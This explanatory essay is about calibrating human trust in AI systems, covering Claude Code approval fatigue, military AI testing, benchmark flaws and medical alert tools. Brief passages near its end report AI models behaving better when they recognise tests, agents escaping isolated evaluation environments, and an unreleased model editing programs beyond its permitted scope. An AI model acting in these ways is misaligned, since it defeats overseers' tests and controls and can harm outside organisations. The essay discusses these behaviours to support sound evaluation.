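Each of these experiments measured people over only a short series of tasks, but a company that runs an AI product can follow what people do for months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval.

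New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did this in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did it in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

Experienced users interrupt more often, which is not what one would expect if they were simply becoming careless. Anthropic concludes that they stop approving every step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible, but interruptions aren't necessarily corrections. When Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 of them, only 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough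 help. The Decoder notes that although experienced users grant more freedom, they don't intervene much more often.

Some of the increase must come from the change in settings, because a user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. But something else has probably changed as well. Suppose auto-approved sessions rose from 20 to 40 per cent of the total and nothing else changed. Interruptions could then rise from 5 to 9 per cent only if users interrupted 21 per cent of turns with auto-approval and 1 per cent without it, which is a very large difference. If they interrupted twice as often with auto-approval, the overall rate would rise only from 5 to 5.8 per cent. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more human input even if the quality of supervision stayed the same.

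The experienced users may also have differed from other newcomers from the start. In a group of 100 newcomers, 20 might always use auto-approval and 80 might never use it. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share using auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their behaviour. Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Such heavy users are unlikely to resemble the average newcomer. The study would need to follow the same people from their tenth session to their 750th to show how much each of them changed.

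Anthropic's data on the longest turns show how hard it is to separate these effects. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. It grew steadily, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust was part of the reason. After mid-January it fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. If new users and the end of the holidays can shorten the longest turns, they can affect other measures of autonomy too.

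At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Users' growing confidence looks justified, because they intervened less as the system improved. However, Claude rated the difficulty and success of these sessions, and Anthropic's staff know its products unusually well.

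### Approving by habit

Six months later, Anthropic published evidence that points much more towards habit. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic engineering article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

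A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97 per cent of the requested actions are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve those and refuse the other 3 per cent, so judging users' attention requires knowing which actions they refuse. Users do seem able to refuse, since they reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code proposes. However, developers may reject a plan as a matter of taste, so this doesn't show that they check plans for danger.

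Anthropic tested users' attention more directly by giving 1,053 paid professional testers coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

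The testers also did worse as a session went on. Early on, they stopped about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they stopped only about 5 per cent. Refusing 3 per cent of prompts at random, the rate at which real users refuse them, would stop 3 per cent of the dangerous commands, so by then the testers were doing little better than chance.

Real users might do better because, unlike the testers, they have their own files to lose. Differences between people may also explain part of the fall within a session, if those who click quickly see more prompts and read each one less carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because the article announces that the automated check will replace manual approval as the default. But the testers' catch rate was so low that even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they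 would still miss more than half.

The experiment covers single sessions, so it shows how attention fades over hours but not what happens over months. It still helps explain the pattern in the February figures. A user who approves every prompt without reading it gets almost no protection and loses time to each interruption. For that user, switching to auto-approval gives up very little safety, and watching the work as a whole may even be safer. Users can therefore make the same switch because their confidence has risen for good reason, or because they have realized they weren't really checking anyway.

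Users can also turn habits into permanent settings. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let it run some commands without asking. Most of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A person who accepts one answer can reconsider when the next arrives, but a rule still applies after the model, the project and perhaps the user's opinion have changed.

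On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. Many people never change a default, so a higher rate of unsupervised work after those dates is weaker evidence of users' confidence than the earlier figures were.

### Learning or complacency?

People may check a system less as they become familiar with it. They may have learned where it fails and concentrate their checks there, or they may have become complacent because it has usually worked, and check less than the risk warrants. In a widely cited 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices, especially when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't remove it.

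Distinguishing learning from complacency requires counting the errors that users catch. Suppose a system makes 40 errors in 1,000 outputs, and a new user checks all 1,000 and catches 30 of the errors. A year later, the same user checks only 200 of 1,000 outputs. If the user has learned where errors occur, and 36 of the 40 are among those 200, careful checking could catch more errors than before with a fifth as many checks. If the user picks outputs at random and checks no better than before, the user will catch about six. A log that records only the number of checks would show 200 in both cases.

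Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to the idea that people can delegate more and also do better. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task, from novice to expert. A typical instruction from a novice set off about five actions by Claude, while one from an expert set off twelve. Sessions by users rated as novices ended in verified success, meaning success with hard evidence such as passing tests, 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher.

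In sessions with clear signs of trouble, experts reached verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for novices. Novices gave up without writing any code in 19 per cent of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

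Anthropic defines expertise as knowledge of the task, not experience with the tool. An accountant who has never used Claude Code counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script has to follow, while someone with 750 sessions may be a novice when they try something new. So the study doesn't show that people get better results merely by using an agent for longer. Part of the link between expertise and success may also come from how Claude made its ratings. It judged expertise partly by whether users corrected the agent or the agent corrected them, and it judged success from the same transcripts, so a session that went badly could make a user look less expert than they were.

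Knowing the subject helps because a user has to recognise a wrong answer to reject it. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) found that people had trouble recognising wrong answers on the hardest problems. The study surveyed students and staff at a German technical university three times over six months, during which daily use of AI rose from 52 to 96 per cent. Participants also worked on four mathematical problems, from a simple percentage to an optimisation with several constraints. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent on the easiest to 48 per cent on the hardest, where participants' belief that their answers were correct exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points.

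They were more realistic about their ability to check their answers. On the hardest problem, the share who said they could prove their answer correct was about 14 points lower than the share who said it was correct. Some of them evidently believed an answer they knew they couldn't verify. As they became familiar with AI, they had made it part of their daily routine, but their confidence still didn't match their results.

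The study is too small to show that experience caused any of this. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and people joined and left between them, so the rise in daily use may partly reflect who answered. The researchers, who call the study a pilot, had no comparison group without AI and ran no statistical tests. The study does give a reason to measure people's confidence in answers separately from their ability to verify them, since the two can diverge.

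### When practice disappears

Familiarity may also affect what people can do without the system. Hümmer and colleagues describe a trade-off that earlier psychologists had noticed, in which handing part of a task to a tool frees attention for other things but can take away the practice that builds and maintains a skill. Their study can't show whether this happened, and they consider six months too short to judge. A convincing test would measure how well people work unaided before and after a long period with AI, and compare them with similar people who didn't use it.

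Any loss of skill would matter because how much people should rely on a system depends partly on how well they can do the task without it. In the earlier example of a $10,000 error, working by hand cost $160 on average. That was cheaper than using the system with a check that catches 80 per cent of errors, unless the system was right at least 92.25 per cent of the time. Suppose the person loses practice and now makes three mistakes in a hundred tasks instead of one. The average cost of working by hand rises to $360, and the threshold falls to 82.25 per cent. The person would now be right to use a system that they should have refused before, so each of their choices could look sensible while their results got worse.

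The same loss could weaken the checks. If the person catches 60 per cent of the system's errors instead of 80, and the system is right 95 per cent of the time, the average cost of a checked output nearly doubles, from $105 to $205. That is still cheaper than working by hand at $360, so the person should keep using the system. An employer who tracked only the system's accuracy and how often staff relied on it would miss the increase, because neither would have changed.

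## What do testers need to establish before release?

Testers have to judge a system before anyone has much experience of using it. They decide what conditions it must meet before release, which uses to approve, and what warnings to include. For example, they might release an office assistant for summarising documents but not for searching for past events, or release it for both with a warning that it sometimes invents events.

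The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises US government test teams on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system and can change it. It deals mainly with machine learning, in which a program learns from examples, and describes the testing of chatbots and other generative AI as still in its infancy. One of its hypothetical systems is a detector that regularly samples the air and uses machine learning to recognise a chemical attack. This detector, with some invented figures, can illustrate each step of the testers' work.

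### Intended use and intolerable outcomes

Testers first need to know exactly what the system is meant to do. "Detects chemical weapons" is too vague to test because it leaves out the chemicals, the concentrations and the surroundings. A testable claim might be that the detector recognises any of five named agents at a dangerous concentration within two minutes, outdoors, between −10 and 40 °C.

They also need a list of things that must not happen. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the National Academies committee that one of the office's main aims is to ensure that "intolerable outcomes" do not occur. He added that somebody has to define those outcomes for each AI system and each larger system it becomes part of. For the detector, failing to sound during an attack is clearly intolerable. Constant false alarms may be intolerable too, because soldiers would soon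 stop putting on their masks.

The Department of Defense uses the detector as an example of how developers can pursue the wrong goal. If their contract rewards them only for detecting attacks, they will train the detector to raise the alarm at the slightest doubt. If it took a sample every ten minutes and raised a false alarm on 2 per cent of clean samples, soldiers would get about three false alarms a day. Testers should therefore find out what the developers trained the system to maximise, and warn the project's managers if it conflicts with what commanders want.

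*Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a checklist for turning gaps in the developers' preparation into tests. Testers run the hardware up to its limits if the developers have defined them, and until it fails if they haven't. If the developers have no procedure for replacing the model, testers ask them to demonstrate a replacement. The proposal comes from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. In September 2025, MITRE was still looking for projects to try it on. A completed checklist would show that the developers had followed good practice, but the system could still fail.

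### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose the detector's performance depends on ten conditions, such as temperature, humidity and wind, and each has five possible settings. That makes about 9.8 million combinations. At one test a minute, day and night, testing them all would take more than 18 years.

Aircraft testers face a similar number of possible conditions, but they can test a few and estimate the rest because an aircraft's behaviour usually changes smoothly within its limits of height, speed and weather. They also know from physics where to expect sudden changes, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense warns that in most cases no comparable theory predicts where a machine-learning system's behaviour will change abruptly. Its failures may be scattered across ordinary conditions rather than found at the extremes.

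A detector that works at 20 and 30 degrees might fail at 25 when a certain kind of diesel engine is running nearby. Testers who use standard test designs assume that results between two tested points will resemble the results at those points, which makes such a system look more predictable than it is. They may also be unable to reproduce a failure, because they can't recreate exactly the same air, and a tiny difference in the input can change the output.

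The department concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Evaluators still have to make claims about untested conditions, and often about later versions of the model. Test results alone can't support these claims, so evaluators also need evidence about the training data, the design and how the system fails.

### Sampling ordinary conditions and searching for failures

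To estimate how well the detector will usually work, testers need a sample that resembles the conditions in which it will be used. Developers typically set aside 10 to 30 per cent of their data for testing, and they can reserve part of that for outside testers. But if all the data come from a dry test range, the detector may do well on the reserved part and then fail on a humid coast.

According to the National Academies committee, NVIDIA's vehicle-safety team asks whether each example in its data could really occur and whether the examples include everything that could affect safety. Testers can check the examples one at a time, but this won't reveal what is missing. The team therefore replays recordings of real drives, adds rare events to the recordings, simulates whole drives, and tests cars on tracks and public roads.

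A representative sample will usually miss rare failures, so testers also need to search for them, using each result to choose the next test. If the detector misses an agent in light smoke, testers might vary the smoke and humidity until they know the levels at which it starts to fail.

Searching for failures finds them faster, but it doesn't show how often they will happen in use. A hundred failures found this way might all involve conditions that soldiers meet once in ten years. Testers should therefore report these results separately from the system's average performance.

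The Department of Defense notes that the automated tools for such searches all require an approved simulation to run in. Yet it also summarises guidance from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) that simulations are not yet ready for testing AI under mission conditions. Testers can confirm a simulated failure by reproducing it in the real world, but a simulated success is harder to interpret because the simulation may have left out conditions that would have made the system fail.

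A system that sometimes fails may still be fit for release if it has a fallback. The department describes a design much like NVIDIA's pairing of a neural network with conventional software, in which a monitor switches to the simpler program whenever the AI model seems unreliable. If the model fails on 1 per cent of inputs, the system's failure rate drops to 0.1 per cent, provided the monitor catches nine in ten of those failures and the simpler program handles all the inputs it is given correctly. Testers have to check each of those assumptions, and whether switching back and forth causes new problems.

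### Testing people and system together

A detector that works perfectly is of little use if soldiers ignore it. David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose framework the National Academies committee recommends, counts correct use by a system's intended users as part of its trustworthiness.

The Department of Defense therefore includes calibrated trust in what testers should assess. Following the CDAO, it considers trust calibrated when people's reliance on a system matches its performance, and it tells testers to measure this across operating conditions. They should also find out whether users know the system's limits and can predict what it will do.

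Suppose soldiers hear a detector give 40 alarms in an exercise and estimate how likely each one is to be real. In clear air, 19 of 20 alarms are real, but in smoke only 12 of 20 are. If the soldiers are 85 per cent confident in both settings, their confidence is 10 points too low in clear air and 25 points too high in smoke. Testers could train soldiers to treat alarms in smoke differently, though 20 alarms give only a rough estimate of the detector's accuracy there (a 95 per cent interval from 36 to 81 per cent).

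The CDAO wants testers to assess training with representative soldiers, not engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. The test should also last long enough for participants to get tired or bored. Anthropic's coding testers stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, a decline that a short trial would not have shown.

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop methods for this kind of testing. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe the Army's part of the work, on AI-enabled weapons. They measured trust among more than 80 soldiers during table-top exercises, mock battles, simulations and engineering events, and wrote a survey specifically for AI weapons.

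Mezzacappa and colleagues also recorded soldiers using real systems in a live exercise, then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems. The combination is useful because the live exercise shows problems that nobody thought to ask about, while the virtual experiment lets researchers put many soldiers in the same situation and change one thing at a time.

A trust survey can't replace a record of what soldiers do. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* describes crews who operated armed, unmanned vehicles alongside a manned one. The crews often reached qualifying scores in live-fire gunnery but reported low to moderate trust. They did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training.

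A qualifying score may show very little about the automation if the crew did most of the aiming by hand. Suppose a crew passes by hitting 80 of 100 targets, but it aimed at 80 targets by hand and hit 70, while the automation aimed at the other 20 and hit 10. Testers who recorded only the total would approve an aiming system that hit only half its targets. They need to know whether the crew or the automation did each task, and why the crew avoided the automation. The crew may have been too cautious or may have noticed that the automation was poor.

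Some systems report their own confidence, which testers can also check. In a study by Mezzacappa et al., 22 soldiers answered a questionnaire about how high an AI's reported confidence would have to be before they would act. The questions covered human targets, four-legged robots and vehicles. In a pilot questionnaire, ten soldiers answered a similar question under stricter and looser rules for opening fire.

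Asking soldiers how confident a system must be before they would act on its output can help engineers decide when it should alert them, but only if the system's reported confidence is accurate. If soldiers would act at 90 per cent, and the system is right only 70 per cent of the time when it reports 90, they will make many mistakes even though their threshold is sensible. Testers can check for this by counting how many of the outputs marked 90 per cent are right. They should also watch soldiers make real choices, since people don't always act at the threshold they give in a questionnaire.

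### Setting release criteria

As with the FDA's change control plans, testers should set the conditions for release before they see the results. For the detector, the conditions might look like this:

| Condition for release | Evidence | If the evidence falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Detects at least 95% of attacks with the named agents | About 60 varied trials without a miss | Use it only alongside another detector |
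| Averages no more than one false alarm a month | 90 days of ordinary air without a false alarm | Confirm alarms with a second device |
| Warns users when its sensor fails | Staged failures of every known kind | Delay release until engineers fix it |
| Soldiers respond correctly in clear air and smoke | Exercises that include false alarms and missed attacks | Change the training or display and test again |

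Ten detectors could complete 90 detector-days in nine days, but they would be tested in only nine days of weather. The table also allows for several outcomes, because some failures warrant a restriction and others should stop the release.

The same Pentagon test official asked the National Academies committee, "How much testing is enough?" The committee didn't answer this in its 2023 report. The Department of Defense goes a little further in its guidebook, warning that AI systems may need more test points, spread more widely, than standard methods suggest. But it says the choice of measures depends on the mission, so it gives no general number.

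One possible rule is to stop when more testing would cost more than it is worth. Suppose another month of tests would cost $200,000 and reduce the chance of releasing a $10 million flaw from 5 to 4 per cent. The month would save $100,000 on average, so it wouldn't be worthwhile. But testers rarely know the chance that an undiscovered flaw exists, so the rule is easier to use for comparing two tests than for deciding when to stop. It is also a poor rule where a flaw could kill people.

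It is also becoming harder to say when testing ends. The Air Force traditionally separated developmental testing, which checks safety and technical specifications, from operational testing, in which representative personnel use the system under realistic conditions. A system that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. The National Academies committee found no clear distinction between these phases for AI. If the detector fails on a humid coast, for example, engineers may have to retrain it and repeat the technical tests.

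The Department of Defense responds by spreading both kinds of testing across a system's life. It wants tests under realistic conditions with ordinary users to begin early in development, and developmental tests to continue after release. This should reveal problems while they are easier to fix. But it could also weaken the testers' independence, because the department expects the data scientists who prepare the data to do much, perhaps all, of the testing of those data. A team that forgot about humid air when it collected examples will probably forget it again when it checks them. Projects should therefore keep some test data that the developers never see, and give someone outside the project the power to stop a release.

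### Recording what nobody tested

Users can respect a system's limits only if testers tell them what those limits are. For the detector, testers might usefully record that in three of ten trials in heavy smoke it missed one agent, and that nobody tested it in snow or at sea. Soldiers could then carry a second device in smoke, and they would know that the lack of reported failures in snow is not evidence that the detector works there.

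The Department of Defense recommends that developers supply a "model card", which describes the model's purpose and known shortcomings, and a "data card", which describes where the data came from and how the developers processed them. These give testers a good start, but developers can list only the problems they know about. Testers should add the conditions they didn't test, the version they tested and any behaviour they couldn't explain. The department expects officials to ask about unexplained behaviour before operational testing begins, including how the test team would detect and stop it.

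Scattered failures are hard to describe briefly. An aircraft manual can give a maximum speed, but a detector that fails at odd combinations of smoke, heat and exhaust has no simple limit to state. Testers may have to choose a simpler restriction, such as telling soldiers not to rely on the detector near running engines, even though this also rules out some safe uses.

### When good test results mislead

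Even a well-chosen pass mark is of little use if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that developers have used to compare AI models. Automatic tests decide whether a solution is correct. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and argued that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

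Faulty tests can lower a model's score, and leaked answers can raise it. At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems had faulty tests, so a model that solved every problem but had all 82 of those solutions rejected would score only 83.6 per cent. A model that had memorised leaked answers could score higher while being worse at new problems. OpenAI competes on this benchmark, so it isn't a neutral judge, but Epoch AI also rated it "Flawed" in September. Testers can reduce both faults by reading a sample of rejected solutions and by writing new problems that they keep private.

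Test results can also mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 80 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, only about 600 of them show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. This raises the upper bound on its failure rate in ordinary use from 0.1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If the model recognised every test, the trials would provide no evidence about ordinary use.

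Testers could run the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test, such as an invented company name, and once with realistic files and messages. If the model behaves better in the obvious test, testers have reason to be less confident in its other good results. Similar behaviour in both versions is only weak reassurance, because the model may have recognised both as tests. Asking the model whether it is being tested doesn't resolve this, because the question itself suggests a test.

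Testers can also be wrong about the test environment. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under evaluation reached real organisations' systems from environments that were supposed to be isolated. Such a breach can harm outsiders, and it may invalidate the results because the agent had access to information or tools the testers had not planned for. Before an evaluation starts, testers should try to connect to the outside world from within the environment, and monitor its connections throughout the evaluation.

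### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but shelved the release in September because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). For example, an agent asked to fix one program might exceed its scope by changing another it had no permission to touch.

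A more capable model can fail such a condition more easily than a weaker one, because it can do more outside its task. High scores in coding or mathematics don't make up for failing it. A customer who gives an agent access to a company's files needs to know both that the agent can do the work and that it will leave everything else alone.

OpenAI set the conditions, ran the tests and made the decision itself. It had a strong commercial reason to release the model, so its decision not to release it is fairly good evidence that the tests found a real problem. If OpenAI had decided to release the model through the same process, that would have been weaker evidence that no problem existed.

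The public learned of the decision and its general reason through a newspaper report. To judge whether the decision was right, outsiders would also need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, what it counted as exceeding the scope, how often that happened, how much harm it could have done, what the pass mark was and whether OpenAI chose it before seeing the results. Without these details, nobody outside the company can tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra narrowly missed a strict standard or badly failed a lenient one. The same details would help customers judge its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, since a new version number doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the behaviour or changed the condition for release.

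Some secrecy about tests is reasonable. Leaked test problems lose much of their value, and the Department of Defense warns that even a public request for bids can reveal gaps in military AI to adversaries. But developers can usually publish the number of trials, the failure rate and the pass mark without revealing the problems. If even those figures would help an enemy, testers can give them in confidence to the people who will use or authorise the system.

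## What do operators need to know while they use the system?

Suppose a nurse on a night shift gets an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and has to decide whether to wake a doctor. A test report might give the alert system's average accuracy over thousands of patients in other hospitals. That is useful, but the nurse also needs to know whether the system works on this ward, how it fails, how to notice a failure and what to do then.

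Pilots learn the answers to these questions before they rely on an aircraft. According to the National Academies committee, their classes cover the aircraft's normal performance, the critical failures to expect, and how to respond when cockpit instruments show that a system is getting worse. They then practise in simulators and in flight. The committee writes that crews adapt fairly quickly even to systems as complicated as terrain-following radar.

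Operators of AI systems rarely get such training, and part of it would be hard to provide, because a wrong sepsis score looks just like a right one, whereas a failing engine usually shows up on an instrument. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, Tate (2021) writes that a commander needs enough evidence to authorise the system, while an operator needs to rely on it at the right times, which also takes a suitable interface, training and familiarity. Training can't make up for every poor design, though. Tate's example is a self-driving car whose driver must suddenly act after hours of boredom.

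For the nurse, the difference might look like this:

| The nurse's question | What a test report usually offers | What would help on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work here? | Average accuracy at the hospitals in the test | How many of this ward's last 100 alerts were right |
| How does it fail? | The share of cases it missed | The kinds of patient it misses |
| How will I notice? | Very little | A message when the system lacks data it needs |
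| What do I do then? | Very little | Who examines the patient, and how soon |

### Mammography in the laboratory and the clinic

Computer-aided detection for mammography marks suspicious spots on an X-ray of the breast, and a radiologist decides whether they need further examination. In a 2003 laboratory study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms that had originally been judged clear, including 31 from women who were later found to have cancer. With the computer's marks, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42 per cent of readings, up from 32 per cent without them. They also recalled more healthy women, 24 per cent instead of 17.

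The FDA had approved the technology in 1998, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for its use in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74 per cent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared mammograms that radiologists had read in ordinary practice between 2003 and 2009, about 496,000 with the software and 130,000 without it. They used cancer registries to identify which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year.

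The software made no measurable difference. Radiologists caught 85.3 per cent of cancers with it and 87.3 per cent without it, a gap small enough to be due to chance. With or without it, they correctly cleared about 91.5 per cent of healthy women and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software didn't change the result, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

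The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software caught 83.3 per cent of cancers with it and 89.6 per cent without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it covers only a subgroup. Radiologists may also have used the software on harder cases, because its use was not randomised.

One likely reason for the disappointing results is that cancer was much rarer in the clinic than in the laboratory. In the laboratory, about a quarter of the cases involved cancer, and 38 per cent of the women whom radiologists recalled with the software's help had it. In the clinic, about one mammogram in 200 was followed by a cancer diagnosis, and only 4 per cent of the recalled women had cancer. Lehman and colleagues calculate that even if the software increased the number of cancers found by 20 per cent, radiologists would find one more per 1,000 women and would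 have to tell it apart from 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

Tate mentions another explanation, the "laboratory effect", in which people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Radiologists may also have treated the absence of a mark as reassurance. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier study in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible lesions if the software hadn't marked them. Operators therefore need to know what the absence of an alert means, as well as what an alert means.

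Newer software has done better in a different role. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with more than 105,000 women, AI scored each mammogram, and two radiologists read those with high scores while one read the rest. In results published in 2025, this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 when two radiologists read every mammogram. False alarms were about equally common, and the radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings. In follow-up results from 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was no worse. Because MASAI took place within a working screening programme, it is much better evidence about practice than a laboratory reading test. Its results still apply to one way of using AI, in a country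 where two radiologists normally read each mammogram.

### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

The software company Epic Systems sells a model that uses hospital records to calculate a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed the first version using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals then adopted it.

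Epic reported an *area under the curve* (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63.

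At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of all hospital stays but missed 67 per cent of those with sepsis. Only 12 per cent of the flagged patients had sepsis. A correct alert helps only if the staff haven't already acted, and just 183 of the 6,971 flagged patients, or one in 38, had sepsis and hadn't received timely antibiotics.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh says Epic's definition is less useful to hospitals and patients, though its analysis wasn't wrong. Jercich reports in *Research suggests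 Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study's findings. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled outside tests of the model's first version and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, and its AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 was in line with Epic's own figures. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of cases:

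| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory would have to relearn what the scores mean. With these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but be far too low to trigger one at Emory.

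The last row shows a limit that staff could learn, as pilots learn an aircraft's limits. In a patient's first hour, the model isn't reliable without a blood count result, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. Until the result arrives, a nurse who knows this can disregard a low score and judge the patient by examination. The AUC doesn't reflect this limit, because it covers only the patients who remained in the test.

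A sepsis model can have a good AUC and still give staff mostly false alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version of the model when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. A patient who stays for several days gets hundreds of scores. In the per-stay calculation, the stay counts as a success if any one of those scores crosses the threshold before sepsis begins, even if the staff had good reason to ignore that alert. Counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital that wants a list of patients to watch could reasonably use the per-stay figure, but a nurse deciding whether to respond to a particular alert needs the per-prediction figure.

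None of these figures shows whether patients do better. The four-site study was observational and wasn't designed to measure deaths. It also can't show how well the second version works without local adjustment, because all four sites had adjusted it. Staff also need to know which version they have. In August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations were using the second version and more than 100 were still using the first.

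### Why operators' own experience misleads them

An operator who works with a system every day might expect to learn its local error rate without any study. But everyday experience can badly understate it. According to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, even the doctors who worked with Epic's first version had overestimated it. (NHLBI is the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute.)

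Part of the problem is simple arithmetic. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 summaries and 100 of them contain a serious error. The user checks 10 per cent of the summaries, chosen at random, and so looks at about ten of the errors. If the user notices half of those, that makes five errors in 1,000 summaries, an apparent error rate of 0.5 per cent. The true rate is 10 per cent, which is twenty times as high. In general,

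apparent error rate = share checked × share of errors noticed × true error rate

The user can correct for the first factor by dividing the five errors by the 100 summaries checked, which gives 5 per cent. Correcting for the second is harder, because the user doesn't know how many errors they missed. One way to estimate this is to have a colleague check the same 100 summaries independently. Suppose the colleague finds six errors, including three of the user's five. If those six are also three-fifths of all the errors, there are about ten in total. This estimate will be too low if both people overlook the same subtle mistakes, which they probably will to some extent.

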